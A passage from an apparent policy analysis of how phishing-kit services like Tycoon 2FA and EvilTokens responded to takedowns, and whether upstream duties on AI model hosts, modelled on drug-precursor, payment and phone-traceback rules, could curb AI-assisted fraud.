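The date of each count explains much of the difference. CrowdStrike stopped counting in March and concluded that the service had recovered. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) shows a decline by April. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) continues to June and records most of the collapse in May, when volume fell by 74 per cent. The attack-for-hire market instead fell at once and then recovered. A judgement made three weeks after a takedown could therefore be wrong in either case.

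Microsoft puts the total fall at 92 per cent, measured from the average for the second half of 2025. Its monthly percentages imply that volume had already dropped to roughly 9 million by February, before the takedown. The fall from February's level is a little under 90 per cent.

It is also unclear what caused the earlier drop. Microsoft suggests that the action against RedVDS may have contributed to a 54 per cent fall in January. But volume had also fallen sharply in December, before that action, and it rose by 44 per cent in February. If losing RedVDS did hurt Tycoon's customers, they found other computers within weeks.

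Action by the companies whose services the kit relied on may have mattered more than the domain seizures. Cloudflare shut down the projects on its network that supported Tycoon, and Microsoft says the loss of Cloudflare's protection made the kit's pages easier to scan and remove. Ordinary servers were much easier to replace. Okta saw the kit appear on four new networks, with new infrastructure showing up within a day or two. By the spring, more than 40 per cent of newly observed Tycoon domains used .ru, which spammers had moved to after China tightened its domain rules in 2009.

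### Whether the buyers moved to EvilTokens

A takedown helps victims less if the criminals switch to another service. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) attributes Tycoon's rise partly to earlier action against two rivals, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. The timing is consistent with this for Caffeine, since Microsoft seized its successor's domains in November 2024. It fits less well for RaccoonO365, because Okta's count of Tycoon attempts peaked at 11,199 in July 2025 and had nearly halved by August, before Microsoft seized RaccoonO365's sites.

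Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) reports more activity after Tycoon fell from similar kits, namely Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy, Sneaky 2FA and Whisper 2FA, some of which used tools that had belonged to Tycoon. Microsoft found that no single service had replaced Tycoon at a comparable scale by June, and concluded that most of its customers had not moved to new infrastructure. Both accounts can be right if some buyers moved to several smaller kits and others stopped, at least for a time.

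Some evidence suggests that criminals moved from Tycoon to EvilTokens and similar kits, which trick victims into entering a sign-in code. Proofpoint's *Device Code Phishing is an Evolution in Identity Takeover* reports that Tycoon's operator began selling this kind of phishing after the takedown. Proofpoint also found a sign-in-code campaign, probably run by a former Tycoon customer, that reused a PDF containing an old Tycoon link. Okta noticed that recent sign-in-code campaigns hide from investigators in much the same way as Tycoon's did.

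EvilTokens went on sale in mid-February, before the takedown. According to AI Shield Daily (2026), the security company Push Security had already seen a 15-fold rise in sign-in-code phishing pages by the start of March, and the rise reached 37.5-fold by 4 April. Because the technique was already spreading fast, we can't tell from these figures how many buyers switched because of the takedown and how many would have switched anyway because the new method worked better.

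Nobody has published a count of Tycoon customers who moved to EvilTokens, but someone could attempt one. The attack-for-hire study used the log of visitors to seized sites to find that about a quarter of the visitors had tried more than one service. Microsoft and its partners also seized the domains behind Tycoon's control panel, and buyers who kept trying to log in would have left similar traces.

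The sign-in-code market has since survived the loss of EvilTokens. On 21 May 2026 the FBI publicly warned about a rival kit, Kali365. ThreatRoundup's *Kali365 Never Died* (2026) summarises the work of the researcher Newton Paul, who found that the kit split in two afterwards. A descendant called Nova, which shares 83 per cent of its code with the last version of Kali365 that resellers used, is now the most common phishing panel Paul sees, with 147 panels online. Nova's first version appeared on 16 September, the day after Microsoft seized EvilTokens' websites. The timing may be a coincidence, but Nova would have given former EvilTokens customers an alternative.

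### Where upstream duties have worked

Measures against suppliers have worked best when criminals depended on very few of them. In 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make the country's methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions within about 18. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) found a similar dependence among spammers, with a handful of banks processing the payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software they advertised.

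The market for hosted models resembles those markets only for the most capable models, which four or five companies sell. A criminal whom they all refuse has to use a weaker model or steal access. Dozens of hosts serve small open-weight models like the ones in EvilTokens, and a kit seller can switch hosts as easily as Tycoon replaced its servers. Cloudflare's case suggests a middle category of companies that have competitors but offer something those competitors don't match, such as very fast or very cheap processing. A refusal by such a company might slow a kit down without stopping it.

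Phone companies can trace an illegal call to its source because each company on the route records which company passed it the call. A request to an AI model may also pass through a chain of resellers, and each reseller could keep a similar record. No rule currently requires this, and unauthorised resellers would ignore such a rule.

The phone rules also work because they hold each company responsible for the company that passes calls to it. A register of AI resellers modelled on the FCC's database would cover a business like OpenRouter, but not the proxy networks that open accounts under false names.

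Easy verification is the condition that hosted models meet best, at least in some countries. A Dane with a digital ID can prove who they are in a minute, and OpenAI's existing check takes only a few minutes. But API providers sell worldwide, and many customers come from countries with no online identity service that an American host could consult. Easy checks can also fail. As the Philippine register shows, a system that has to enrol millions of people quickly may accept almost any photograph.

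### The missing trail

Fraud in all these industries leaves a trace that investigators can follow to a supplier. A victim who sends money to a fraudster has an account number, a phone call leaves records and a phishing link contains a domain name. A forged email does not show which model wrote it. Google can put a statistical watermark in text from its Gemini models, but a four-sentence payment request gives a detector little text to analyse, and translating or rewriting it weakens the watermark further. Investigators would therefore usually have no starting point for the kind of traceback that made the phone rules enforceable.

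This also makes it harder to tell whether a duty works. The FCC could see warranty calls fall by 99 per cent because people receive calls and complain about them. If every host closed every kit seller's account, nobody could count the AI-written forged emails this had prevented. Regulators would have to rely on the price and quality of kits, as drug researchers rely on price and purity, or on undercover tests like the one Findley and colleagues ran.

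A late warning is also less useful to a host than to a bank. A bank can sometimes freeze a transfer hours after the fraud, but a host cannot take back an answer it has sent and can only refuse later requests.

AI hosts often have better evidence of a customer's purpose than banks or phone companies do. Banks have to guess it from amounts and dates, and phone companies don't normally listen to calls, but a kit seller often has to tell the model what the purpose is. The poor results of bank monitoring therefore may not fully apply to AI hosts.
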